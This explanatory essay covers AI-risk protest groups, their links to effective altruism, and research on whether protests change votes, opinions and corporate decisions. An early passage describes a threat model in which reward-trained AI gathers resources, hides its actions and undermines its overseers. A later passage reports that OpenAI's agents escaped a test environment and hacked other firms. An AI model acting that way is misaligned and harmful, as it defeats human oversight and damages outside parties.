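# Can public protest advance AI safety, and why have effective altruists been wary of it?

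## Who protests about AI risk, and what is effective altruism?

Protests over AI risk are demonstrations against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. The protesters usually demand that those companies stop or slow down. One of the earliest protests took place in 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By 2026 the larger marches, in London and San Francisco, drew a few hundred people each. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its members supplied much of the early money and staff for research into the dangers that the marchers warn about, but most of them did not join the protests.

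### The fear and the demand

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, summarised the argument in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is worried partly about how AI is trained, Mint reported in *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Developers reward a system for good results, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. In theory, a capable enough system could earn more reward by gathering resources, hiding what it does and undermining the people who oversee it.

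The other part is speed. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Once RSI begins, a flaw that engineers might have had time to fix could appear in a system far too advanced for them to correct. Christiano cited an OpenAI prediction that AI could be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months; his own estimate ranged from several months to several years. If RSI produces superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human mental abilities) before anyone has better methods of control, he expects humans to lose control permanently, and "most people could die".

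This opinion is no longer fringe among the people who build AI systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023). Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, did not sign. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

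Such figures are personal judgements that can't be checked against a record of past extinctions. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, credits the AI safety community with foresight about the technology, but says that being right about recent trends does not make its more speculative forecasts true, according to Washington Post reporting carried by Reporter.gr in *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*. This is a fair objection to confidence in the forecasts but a weaker one to caution, since a person can doubt the 10% figure and still want the companies to slow down.

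The protesters mostly ask for a pause in training more capable frontier AI systems. The idea reached the public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked for a six-month pause. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the protest group PauseAI that spring, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that under the letter's terms, every model then in use would remain legal and only large training runs would stop.

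A longer pause needs machinery. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. The agency would approve large training runs. It would forbid any general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, unless the developer could guarantee its safety. "More powerful" meant any one of three things:

- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
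- more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training
- capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's

Inspectors would track the specialised chips, visit data centres and reward whistleblowers. Narrow tools, such as software that reads cancer scans, would be exempt.

Developers passed the GPT-4 line long ago, so a pause today would freeze the technology at a much higher level than envisaged in the 2024 text. A pause would also be difficult to enforce. Aaron Scher presented a similar treaty, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

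Some protesters ask only for a conditional pause, which is a company's commitment to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company gives up almost nothing when it makes this commitment, because it doesn't have to pause until its rivals join, so it is reasonable to demand this of a single chief executive. The commitment also depends heavily on the other pauses being credible, so the organisers of a San Francisco march, Stop The AI Race (2026), wanted independent auditors to check compliance.

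### Protest, lawbreaking and quiet influence

A protest is a public act in which people object to something or demand something in front of those who could change it. In February 2026, around 300 people marched legally past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI policy newsletter Transformer described the march in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

Civil disobedience is deliberate, public and nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end. On 10 August 2026 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before police arrested 13 of them, according to the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that helped organise the action. The students whom Common Dreams quoted in *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's spending on elections, and hardly mentioned extinction. Plenty of protest against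 AI companies has little to do with what researchers mean by AI safety, and organisers disagree about whether to welcome such protest.

An outside strategy seeks change through public pressure, including marches, boycotts and strikes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, used one in September 2025 when he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. An inside strategy seeks change through research, advice, lobbying or jobs within governments and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports, for example, that AI safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the requirements for adversarial testing and transparency in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. AI safety has relied on inside strategies for most of its history. An outside strategy can be legal, as a hunger strike is, and one organisation can pursue both strategies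 at once.

### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruism began in the late 2000s as an argument about charity. In 2007 two former hedge-fund analysts in the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to find the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. The Oxford group drew on an argument the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, that people who can prevent something terrible with little sacrifice ought to do it, however far away the victim lives. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

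To choose among causes, effective altruists ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. The test can be written as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because early money achieves more. An extra $1 million increases a field's budget by 10% if that budget is $10 million, but by only 0.1% if it is $1 billion.

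AI risk scored very well on two of the three criteria. It was enormously important if extinction was a real possibility, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on it. Tractability was always the weak point, since nobody could be sure that research or policy would help. Supporters of protest now use effective altruism's own criteria to make their case. PauseAI's chief executive Maxime Fournes and his co-author Matilda da Rui call movement-building "badly neglected" and argue at length that it is tractable (da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*), though they are asking for money and so have a reason to sound optimistic.

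The movement is a prominent source of money for AI safety. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* names Coefficient Giving as the field's main funder, and discloses that it is also the newsletter's. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of GiveWell and the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors who back AI safety have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade.

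People moved into AI safety after the funding did, or sometimes before it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, has for years steered graduates towards AI safety jobs, including some at the leading AI companies. Researchers with ties to the AI safety movement founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting carried by Reporter.gr. This makes protesting outside these companies awkward, because some of their employees came to AI safety by the same route as the protesters and may be friends of theirs.

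Outsiders often confuse effective altruism with the rationalist community, which gathered around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Rationalists are interested in errors in reasoning and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky's fears about AI shaped the site from the beginning. In 2000, well before effective altruism had a name, he had co-founded the institute that became MIRI. The two communities share members, friends and many habits of speech, but an effective altruist may donate only to malaria prevention and never think about AI, and a rationalist may have no interest in charity.

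AI safety also includes people from outside both communities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winners who signed the 2023 statement, came to it from long careers in academic computer science. Governments and companies employ AI safety specialists who have never belonged to either community.

The marchers are even more mixed. Hunter Glenn lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer adopted AI tools, but he told the Los Angeles Times that he worried more about civilisation than about work (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026). In London, Transformer met picture-book illustrators who accused AI companies of taking their work. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander guessed that about half the participants came "from our conspiracy" and half from groups like those opposing data centres. Trazzi quoted him in an Effective Altruism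 Forum post recruiting for a march (*Michael Trazzi's quick takes*), and other descriptions of the crowds fit his guess.

### The groups

Five organisations account for most of the protests under debate. The table includes ControlAI for contrast because it lobbies and advertises but does not march. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

| Group | Founded | Main demand | Tactics |
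|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | A pause under a binding international treaty | Lawful protest and lobbying; bars illegal acts |
| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent government ban on developing AGI | Nonviolent civil disobedience |
| Pull the Plug | 2025 | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Nonviolent marches and public assemblies |
| Stop the AI Race | 2026 (first march) | A conditional pause by every major company | Nonviolent marches and pickets |
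| Irreplaceable | 2026 | A freeze until the public has a say and a stake in AI | Walkouts, petitions, a lawsuit |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Political action on extinction risk | Lobbying and publicity; no demonstrations |

PauseAI has the closest ties to effective altruism. Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, and Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, now runs it. PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Elmore and Joseph Miller, the AI safety researcher who leads the British branch, came out of effective altruism and the established AI safety community, though Transformer notes that Elmore has grown more critical of both.

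According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because they wanted to take illegal direct action and PauseAI's leaders refused. Members have since blocked OpenAI's doors and gone to trial for it. Stop AI wants governments to shut down every project working towards AGI, including OpenAI's. It is also openly hostile to effective altruism. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed on stage at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

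Neither group accepts violence. After an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member (Fortune, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The suspect had, however, posted on PauseAI's public chat server.

Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race and recruits among effective altruists, but he wants to draw a broader crowd. In July 2026 the group's only demand was still the conditional pause, as Financial Express reported in *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). By November its marchers were calling on the United States and China to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, according to an AFP report in the Greek outlet Enikos, *«Stop The AI Race»*.

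Pull the Plug has different origins. Harry Atkinson had been a story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI UK, which organised the February march with Pull the Plug, says the group focuses on AI's existing harms.

The organisation Irreplaceable is harder to classify. Phil Aroneanu founded it, and veterans of climate campaigns helped to launch it in August 2026. It combines worries about jobs, children and electricity bills with a demand to prevent AI that threatens human existence. In November it joined three other organisations in asking a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, as Common Dreams reported in *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

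Protos called Irreplaceable "ostensibly grassroots" in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. It reported that one of the group's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which takes effective altruist money, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had told effective altruists that Irreplaceable originated at the Center. Protos covers cryptocurrency and plainly dislikes effective altruism, and a shared employee does not show who sets the agenda. The founder's remark is stronger evidence because it came from someone on the AI safety side. Irreplaceable's partners for a national walkout on 20 October included National Nurses United and the Women's March, neither of which is an effective altruist organisation.

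A group can favor lobbying without liking effective altruism, as ControlAI does. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy. Its professional staff collect British parliamentarians' signatures to a statement on extinction risk, and it pays YouTube creators to explain the danger. Its published plan includes more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy.

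## How can a protest change what governments and companies do?

ControlAI can pay staff to meet parliamentarians and make its case. A few hundred volunteers protesting outside usually have no money, votes or anything else to offer that a minister or chief executive wants, so it isn't obvious why either should listen to them. A protest can still work in several ways, each with a step at which it tends to fail.

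### Borrowing power from an audience

Michael Lipsky, in *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968), drew on his studies of rent strikers, civil rights groups and other Americans with little political power. He doubted that fifteen people sitting uninvited in a mayor's office could move a city government by themselves. But they might reach people whose opinions matter to the mayor, whom Lipsky called the mayor's "reference publics". The protesters act, the press reports it, the reference publics react, and the mayor responds to that reaction or to the fear of it.

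A protest can put pressure on a government indirectly, as happened in Northern Ireland in 1968. On 5 October, police baton-charged civil rights marchers in Derry while an Irish television crew filmed. A month later, a British minister told members of the Northern Irish government that the coverage had created strong feeling in Great Britain for "one man – one vote", according to cabinet papers that Turner and De Fazio examined in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. The marchers had little influence over the government in Belfast, but the British government had a lot.

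Protest of this kind raises salience, which is how much weight the public or politicians give an issue relative to others. It depends on the press, because the reference publics never hear of a march that no editor thinks is news. Lipsky warned that even when television covers a protest, it may show only thirty seconds of a half-hour press conference, with no background. Angry statements win coverage and keep members enthusiastic, but they put off potential allies and can keep a leader out of the meetings where officials settle policy. A protest leader has to please members, reporters, third parties and the target at once, and Lipsky thought this strain could wreck a campaign even when conditions favoured it.

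Protest can also fail at the last step, because the target can satisfy the wider public without giving the protesters what they asked for. An official can hold a ceremony, fix the few cases that made the news, set up a special office for emergencies, plead a lack of money or authority, discredit the leaders, or commission a study and wait. Waiting works well against volunteers because few of them can keep up intense activity for long. Lipsky also expected protesters to do better at blocking a policy than at winning a new one. A pause in AI training would involve both, because it would block training runs but also need new inspectors and probably a treaty.

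### What a crowd tells a politician

Politicians can also learn from a march how many people care about something and how strongly. Susanne Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out when a leader should trust that information. In her model, each person has some private information about whether a policy is good. People who live beside a factory, for instance, know things about its smoke that the mayor doesn't. Taking part takes time and effort. If it didn't, people who barely cared would come too, and a leader could learn much less from the size of the crowd.

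Lohmann's model divides people by how strongly they lean towards one policy. Some extremists, meaning people with a strong and fixed preference, march whatever their private information is, because they want to push the leader. Moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home. In between are activist moderates, who march only if what they know gives them reason to, and their presence is the only part of the turnout that carries information. The leader therefore subtracts the expected extremists:

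estimated activist moderates = total turnout − expected turnout of extremists

She changes the policy only if the result exceeds a critical threshold.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why a small march of known enthusiasts tells her so little:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this turnout if worry is widespread ÷ chance of this turnout if worry is rare)

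Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that worry about AI is widespread, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 300 people march, and she recognises them as people who would have come whether or not worry was widespread, her odds stay at 1 to 4. If 20,000 people march, and she judges such a crowd ten times as likely when worry is widespread as when it isn't, her odds rise to 10 to 4, or about 71%.

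Scott Alexander guesses that about half of the people in these crowds belong to the rationalist and AI safety world. If he is right, a politician could discount about half of the 300 people who marched in London. She might also discount many of the others if they were committed opponents of data centres. A hunger strike has a similar weakness. The striker's extreme sacrifice proves that they are sincere, but one person's sincerity is almost no evidence of how many others agree.

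In a later model, from Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), the policymaker learns from people who stay at home as well as from those who act. A march that organisers advertised as huge but that drew a few dozen people could therefore leave a politician less worried than before.

A better argument for small marches comes from Eric Rasmusen (1993), who considered messages that convey only the sender's wish to change a politician's mind. Such a message can still be useful if it prompts the politician to look into the issue herself, since the sender may expect her to change her position once she has. This approach suits protesters who are confident of their case, but it fails if the politician never looks into the issue, or if she does and sides with the companies.

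A politician who expects to lose her seat over AI has a reason to listen to protesters even if they teach her nothing. The threat works only if the protesters who live in her constituency and would switch their votes over AI outnumber the voters she would lose by agreeing with them. Three hundred people spread across Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies come to fewer than one for every two seats. In Northern Ireland, the government's own loyalist voters opposed the civil rights movement, so each concession to the marchers lost the government votes.

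### Recruits and dissenters

People on a march meet each other, even if nobody in power notices it. Some of them later write to legislators, run local branches or learn enough to lobby professionally. Lipsky, who was otherwise pessimistic about protest, thought building an organisation was perhaps the strongest reason to protest, because lasting influence needs resources that don't depend on the sympathy of third parties. Da Rui and Fournes make this case for PauseAI, which they say has used about $600,000 since 2023 to build an organised presence in more than 15 countries, run a campaign across 12 national groups and hold a conference at the European Parliament.

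Those counts of activity don't show that any legislator changed position. When this route fails, it is usually because recruits stop taking part. Lipsky observed that educated volunteers, who have many other uses for their skills, tended to help only sporadically. People who join for the excitement may also not want to do the paperwork. Outside funding can pay for a permanent staff, but then the group has to consider what its funders will object to.

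Protesters can also try to persuade people inside the organization they are targeting to dissent. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers, many of whom already share some of the protesters' fears. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues for talking to them politely and notes that many of PauseAI's staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. Their departure helped PauseAI, but it also removed people who might have objected from within, which is one way this approach can fail.

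In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is hard to give protesters much credit for this, because Axios traced the momentum to sudden leaps in AI capabilities and to alarming disclosures by the companies, including the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other firms. Signing was also fairly safe for employees. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as The Decoder reported. By Lohmann's reasoning, signing with an employer's approval is a weaker signal than signing something that might get an employee fired.

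The post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a greater sacrifice. Researchers would pledge to stop working to make AI more capable for at least K months, provided that at least N employees of every frontier company signed the same pledge. This condition protects the first signers from striking alone, but it also means the plan fails if too few employees sign at even one company.

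### When the target is a company

The public can't vote out a company's managers. King (2011) points out that corporations, unlike states, let only a few senior managers influence decisions, which should make disruption especially important to movements that target them. Lipsky treated boycotts and strikes separately from protest because people who can withhold money or labour already have bargaining power and don't need an audience to supply it.

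Joseph Luders (2010), in *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, proposed that a target compares two costs. The disruption cost is what it loses if the protest continues. The concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand. Turner and De Fazio set out the four responses that his model predicts:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
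| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A protest can change what its target does without changing the target's mind about the issue. In Birmingham, Alabama, the property tycoon Sidney Smyer led the business elite's push for integration in 1963 because a boycott and the disruption around it were hurting the city. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. Opinion polls alone would have made segregation look much stronger than it was. In a chapter called *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders argues that most white southerners, like Smyer, preferred segregation but gained little from it economically or politically, so relatively few organised to defend it.

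Costs don't explain every decision. Turner and De Fazio tested the model on William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs. Civil rights marches put him under growing pressure, and loyalist groups threatened retaliation if he gave way, so the model classes him as a vacillator. But Craig resisted consistently, lost his post for it and went on resisting for years. The government as a whole fits the model better, because its reform plan of November 1968 abolished the extra votes that companies held in local elections but still didn't give every adult a vote. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to include ideology and emotion. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company who sincerely believes that his company must reach superintelligence first may hold out long after the costs favour giving in.

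### Asking an AI company to pause

If protesters demand that one company stop training more capable models while its rivals carry on, the concession cost is enormous. Axios describes the risk as commercial, strategic and technological defeat, and the company's investors would share the loss. PauseAI itself acknowledges that companies can't be expected to give up their competitive advantage for long if others don't. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who rejected this sort of reasoning when company leaders signed the July petition. "They could just stop," he wrote. He is right that they could, but Luders's model is about how much they would lose by stopping.

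The disruption cost, meanwhile, is tiny. Robin Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) described a crowd in the low hundreds, "goofy and polite", with a marching band. A company in this position would probably be a resister. If many customers left or researchers went on strike, it would become a vacillator. It might then offer a safety fund or briefly delay one product, but it would be unlikely to stop.

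Now suppose the protesters ask for a conditional pause instead. The company would stop only alongside its rivals, so none of them could overtake it. The expected cost is roughly:

chance that all the others pause × cost of pausing together

In an invented example, a year's pause costs the company $10 billion if it stops alone and $2 billion if everyone stops. If there is a 2% chance that everyone else joins, the promise has an expected cost of $40 million, 1/250 of the cost of pausing alone. This moves the company to the left-hand column of the table, where strong disruption should make it an accommodator. With weak disruption it should be a conformer and do whatever is normal in its industry, so the first company to promise could matter more than the size of the march.

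But this also means the protesters have won a promise with a 2% chance of stopping anything, unless the promise itself makes the others more likely to join.

It might do so, and game theory explains why. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. With two companies, one company's results might look like this, where higher is better:

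| | Rival keeps training | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps training** | 1 | 3 |
| **Company pauses** | 0 | 2 |

Each company does better by training, whatever its rival does, so both train and both get 1. A company that has promised a conditional pause still gets 1 if its rival keeps training. If the rival has made the same promise and both keep it, each gets 2. The promise therefore lets a company seek the better outcome without risking the worst one, pausing alone. The Future of Life Institute argued similarly in 2023 that a public commitment by all the companies would relieve the competitive pressure on each.

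The marchers' call for independent auditors matters because a rival that pretends to pause and trains in secret gets a payoff of 3 and leaves the honest company with 0. According to The Decoder, the July petition acknowledged that tools for coordinating a slowdown across the frontier don't yet exist. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) thought the companies needed government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind them all at once. Until something like that exists, a company can promise a conditional pause, say truthfully that the condition hasn't been met, and keep training. It would then be much like the official in Lipsky's account who claims he is unable to act, and who persuades people because the claim is partly true.

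The wording of the demand gives companies other ways to avoid stopping. According to Sloan, the San Francisco marchers wanted the promise to cover every major lab "in the world", so a single refusal in China or California would release all the others. Someone must also decide what "credibly" means, and the demand sets no date on which all the companies stop together, so each could wait for the others to go first. Protesters could close these gaps by naming the companies, the inspector, the starting date and a penalty for backing out. Companies would then find the promise much harder to escape, but they would also give up more by making it, and a few hundred polite marchers might no longer be enough to persuade them.

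## What do studies of past protests find?

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how protests affect votes, opinions and laws. Nearly all of their evidence comes from movements far larger than the one against AI.

### Why it is hard to credit a protest

According to polls in Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963. Protesters probably deserve a good deal of the credit, since 1963 was the year of the Birmingham boycott and the March on Washington. But people also march because they already care about an issue, so public concern may have been rising anyway, and the crowds may have grown along with it. President Kennedy also proposed a civil rights bill that June, which would have drawn attention even without protests, although he might not have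 proposed it without Birmingham.

Comparing places instead of dates has the same problem. A town where a large crowd marched probably had more sympathisers to begin with, so it might have voted differently from its neighbours even without the march.

People mostly remember the protests that succeeded, which makes protest look even more effective. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) uses a database of about 110,000 marches, strikes and other political actions in the United States between January 2017 and May 2022. Few Americans could name more than a handful of them. Campaigners who cite the suffragettes are choosing from the few protests that people remember.

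Researchers also concentrate on particular movements. Much of the recent American research is about Black Lives Matter, though it accounted for about 23% of those protests and 13% of the participants. Journals tend to prefer striking results to null ones, so the published studies may well overstate what a typical protest achieves.

### Using the weather

One way around this problem is a natural experiment, which uses chance variation to separate cause from correlation. Rain is useful because it reduces turnout at rallies, and whether it rains on a particular afternoon is unrelated to a county's politics.

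*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed taxes and the Obama administration. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. The deadline fixed the date, so organisers couldn't wait for a dry day. At least a tenth of an inch of rain fell in 588 of the 2,758 counties in the study.

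Rainier places may have different politics, so the researchers compared counties with about the same chance of rain in April. They also adjusted for past votes, income, unemployment and racial make-up. Rain cut attendance roughly in half.

Two hypothetical counties, each with 100,000 people, the same politics and the same chance of rain, can show how the method works. The starting figures for the dry county are invented, but the differences between the two counties are the study's averages.

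| | Dry county | Rainy county | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters, April 2009 | 160 | 78 | 82 |
| Republican votes, November 2010 | 15,000 | 13,960 | 1,040 |

Since only luck separated the counties in April, the rally is the likeliest reason for the gap in November. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of each additional protester:

extra votes per extra protester = 1,040 ÷ 82 ≈ 12.7

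The study's own estimate is 12.6.

This division is valid only if rain affected the later vote solely by keeping people at home. Rain may also have left the people who did come less inspired, and reporters may have skipped rainy rallies whatever their size. In either case, the 82 absences would explain only some of the 1,040 missing votes. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The gap between dry and rainy counties would still be an effect of the rallies, but it wouldn't show how many votes each protester added.

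The estimated number of votes per protester also depends on the attendance figures used. The researchers averaged three sources. With the highest count for each county, the estimated number of people kept away by rain rises from 82 to 170 per 100,000, and the same division gives about six votes per protester. The evidence that the rallies won votes for Republicans is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each protester won twelve.

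Another difficulty is that weather covers whole regions at a time. If it happened to rain in a few states that were drifting towards the Democrats for unrelated reasons, the rain would seem to have reduced the Republican vote. Madestam and colleagues checked for such coincidences by repeating the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, none of which could have affected a rally in 2009.

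For the Republican share of the vote, 9.1% of those irrelevant days produced a bigger apparent effect than the real day did. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%. It falls to 3.7% if only effects in the same direction as the real one are counted, and it was 2.9% when the researchers combined all their outcomes. So the voting result is a bit weak on its own, and the case that the rallies had an effect rests on many different measures having moved the way the researchers predicted.

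### Votes

Dry weather on the day of the rallies raised the Republican share of the 2010 vote by about 1.6 percentage points in a county and 1.9 points in a congressional district. The number of Democratic votes barely changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more Republicans to vote. Madestam and colleagues estimated very roughly that the rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide, but warned that a cautious reading of their statistics would give a much smaller number.

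One afternoon could matter this much because it led people to do more for the movement afterwards. In 2010, counties that had been dry the year before had more local Tea Party organisers per person than rainy ones, a gap of about 13% of the average across all counties. Their rallies that April were about twice as large, and their residents gave more money to a Tea Party fundraising committee.

This finding fits poorly with Lohmann's theory, in which politicians use the size of a crowd to judge how many people care. Dry weather can enlarge a crowd, but it isn't evidence of public opinion, and any mistake a politician made in reading the crowds of April 2009 should have faded as she got better information. But the effect on members of Congress was, if anything, slightly larger in 2010. Madestam and colleagues concluded that people who met at the rallies went on to recruit and persuade others,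 which supports the argument that protest helps build an organisation.

The result may not carry over to AI protests, though. Tea Party recruits had national organisations to join, an election 18 months away and a major party that welcomed their votes. Someone who marches against OpenAI has no equally obvious way to vote. The Tea Party rallies were also much larger. They took place in 542 counties on the same day, with an average of 815 people per county, whereas the London march of February 2026 drew around 300.

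Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 to see whether protesters' tactics change which side gains. He counted a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election, because local news might have covered the protest. He followed the same counties across elections, and also matched exposed counties with unexposed ones of similar size and make-up. Many of his tests use only counties where at least 90% of residents were white, so that the county's vote total is a fair guide to how white people voted.

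Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 points in these comparisons. Nearby protest in which the participants themselves used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so Wasow treats their vote as a measure of support for the protesters' side.

He also used rainfall to estimate how violent protests affected the vote. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, about 95% of them within a week. Where rain made protest less likely that week, Democrats did better in November. He estimates that a violent protest nearby lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in nearly all-white counties. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few protests, had no clear relationship with the vote.

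But simpler comparisons of the same events gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. A single week contains only a few independent patterns of rain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Wasow had no rain test for nonviolent protest, so his favourable finding on it relies on comparisons between similar counties, which might still have differed in ways that no census recorded.

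His best-known claim is that the violence of April 1968 won Richard Nixon the presidency. He simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, restoring about two points to the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, in each exposed county, and Humphrey won 75% of the time. The two points are an estimate from the simpler comparisons, and he subtracted them entirely from Nixon's share. The simulation shows only that a shift of this size could have decided a close election.

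### Opinions

Gethin and Pons looked for every sudden jump in American protest between 2017 and 2022 to avoid relying on famous cases. They found 14 movements they could study using surveys. The 2017 Women's March drew more than four million people within two weeks, while protests against a possible war with Iran drew fewer than 30,000. They tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, including one with nearly 500,000 interviews.

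They made three comparisons, because each has a different weakness:

- the whole country before and after a movement began, which also picks up the effect of whatever news set it off
- the same comparison for movements that people had planned in advance, such as the Women's Marches
- counties with protests against counties without them, which misses any effect that spread through national media

Tweets and searches about the protesters' issue rose sharply on the first day and returned to normal within about two weeks. People also became more likely to name the issue as one of the country's most important problems, but this faded after three or four months. For the planned movements, the effect was about a third as large and was gone after one month.

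Views on policy hardly changed. Gethin and Pons could rule out a change of more than one percentage point in counties with protests compared with counties without them. They also found no consistent effect on how people intended to vote in 2020.

The exception was the wave of protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Liberal answers to questions about race rose by about four points nationwide, and the share of people who would consider voting for Donald Trump fell by two or three. The protests may not have been the cause, because the killing and the news coverage of it could have changed minds without them. The difference between counties with and without protests was smaller, and it did not hold up in all of the economists' checks. Crowd size does not explain why this movement was different, since the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives, against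 gun violence, all had more participants and did not change opinion.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Tea Party study. In October 2010, an average of only 12% of people strongly supported the movement, but strong support was about six percentage points higher in districts where the rallies had been dry. People in those districts were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on the rich and to dislike President Obama. That survey had only about 1,100 respondents, so its estimates are much less precise than those of Gethin and Pons. However, Gethin and Pons's paper has not been peer reviewed.

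The findings on voting conflict less than they seem to. The county comparison in the newer study can rule out changes in support for Trump only if they are larger than three points. The Tea Party rallies moved the vote by less than two, so the comparison could have missed an effect of that size. The national comparison can rule out changes larger than about one point, but it covers only the weeks around each movement's start, and the Tea Party had a year and a half to organise.

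What happened after the marches may explain the rest of the difference between the two studies' findings. Tea Party groups turned to fundraising and regular local meetings, while Gethin and Pons describe many recent movements as spontaneous and without stable leaders. This explanation is plausible, but two studies of different movements in different decades can't confirm it.

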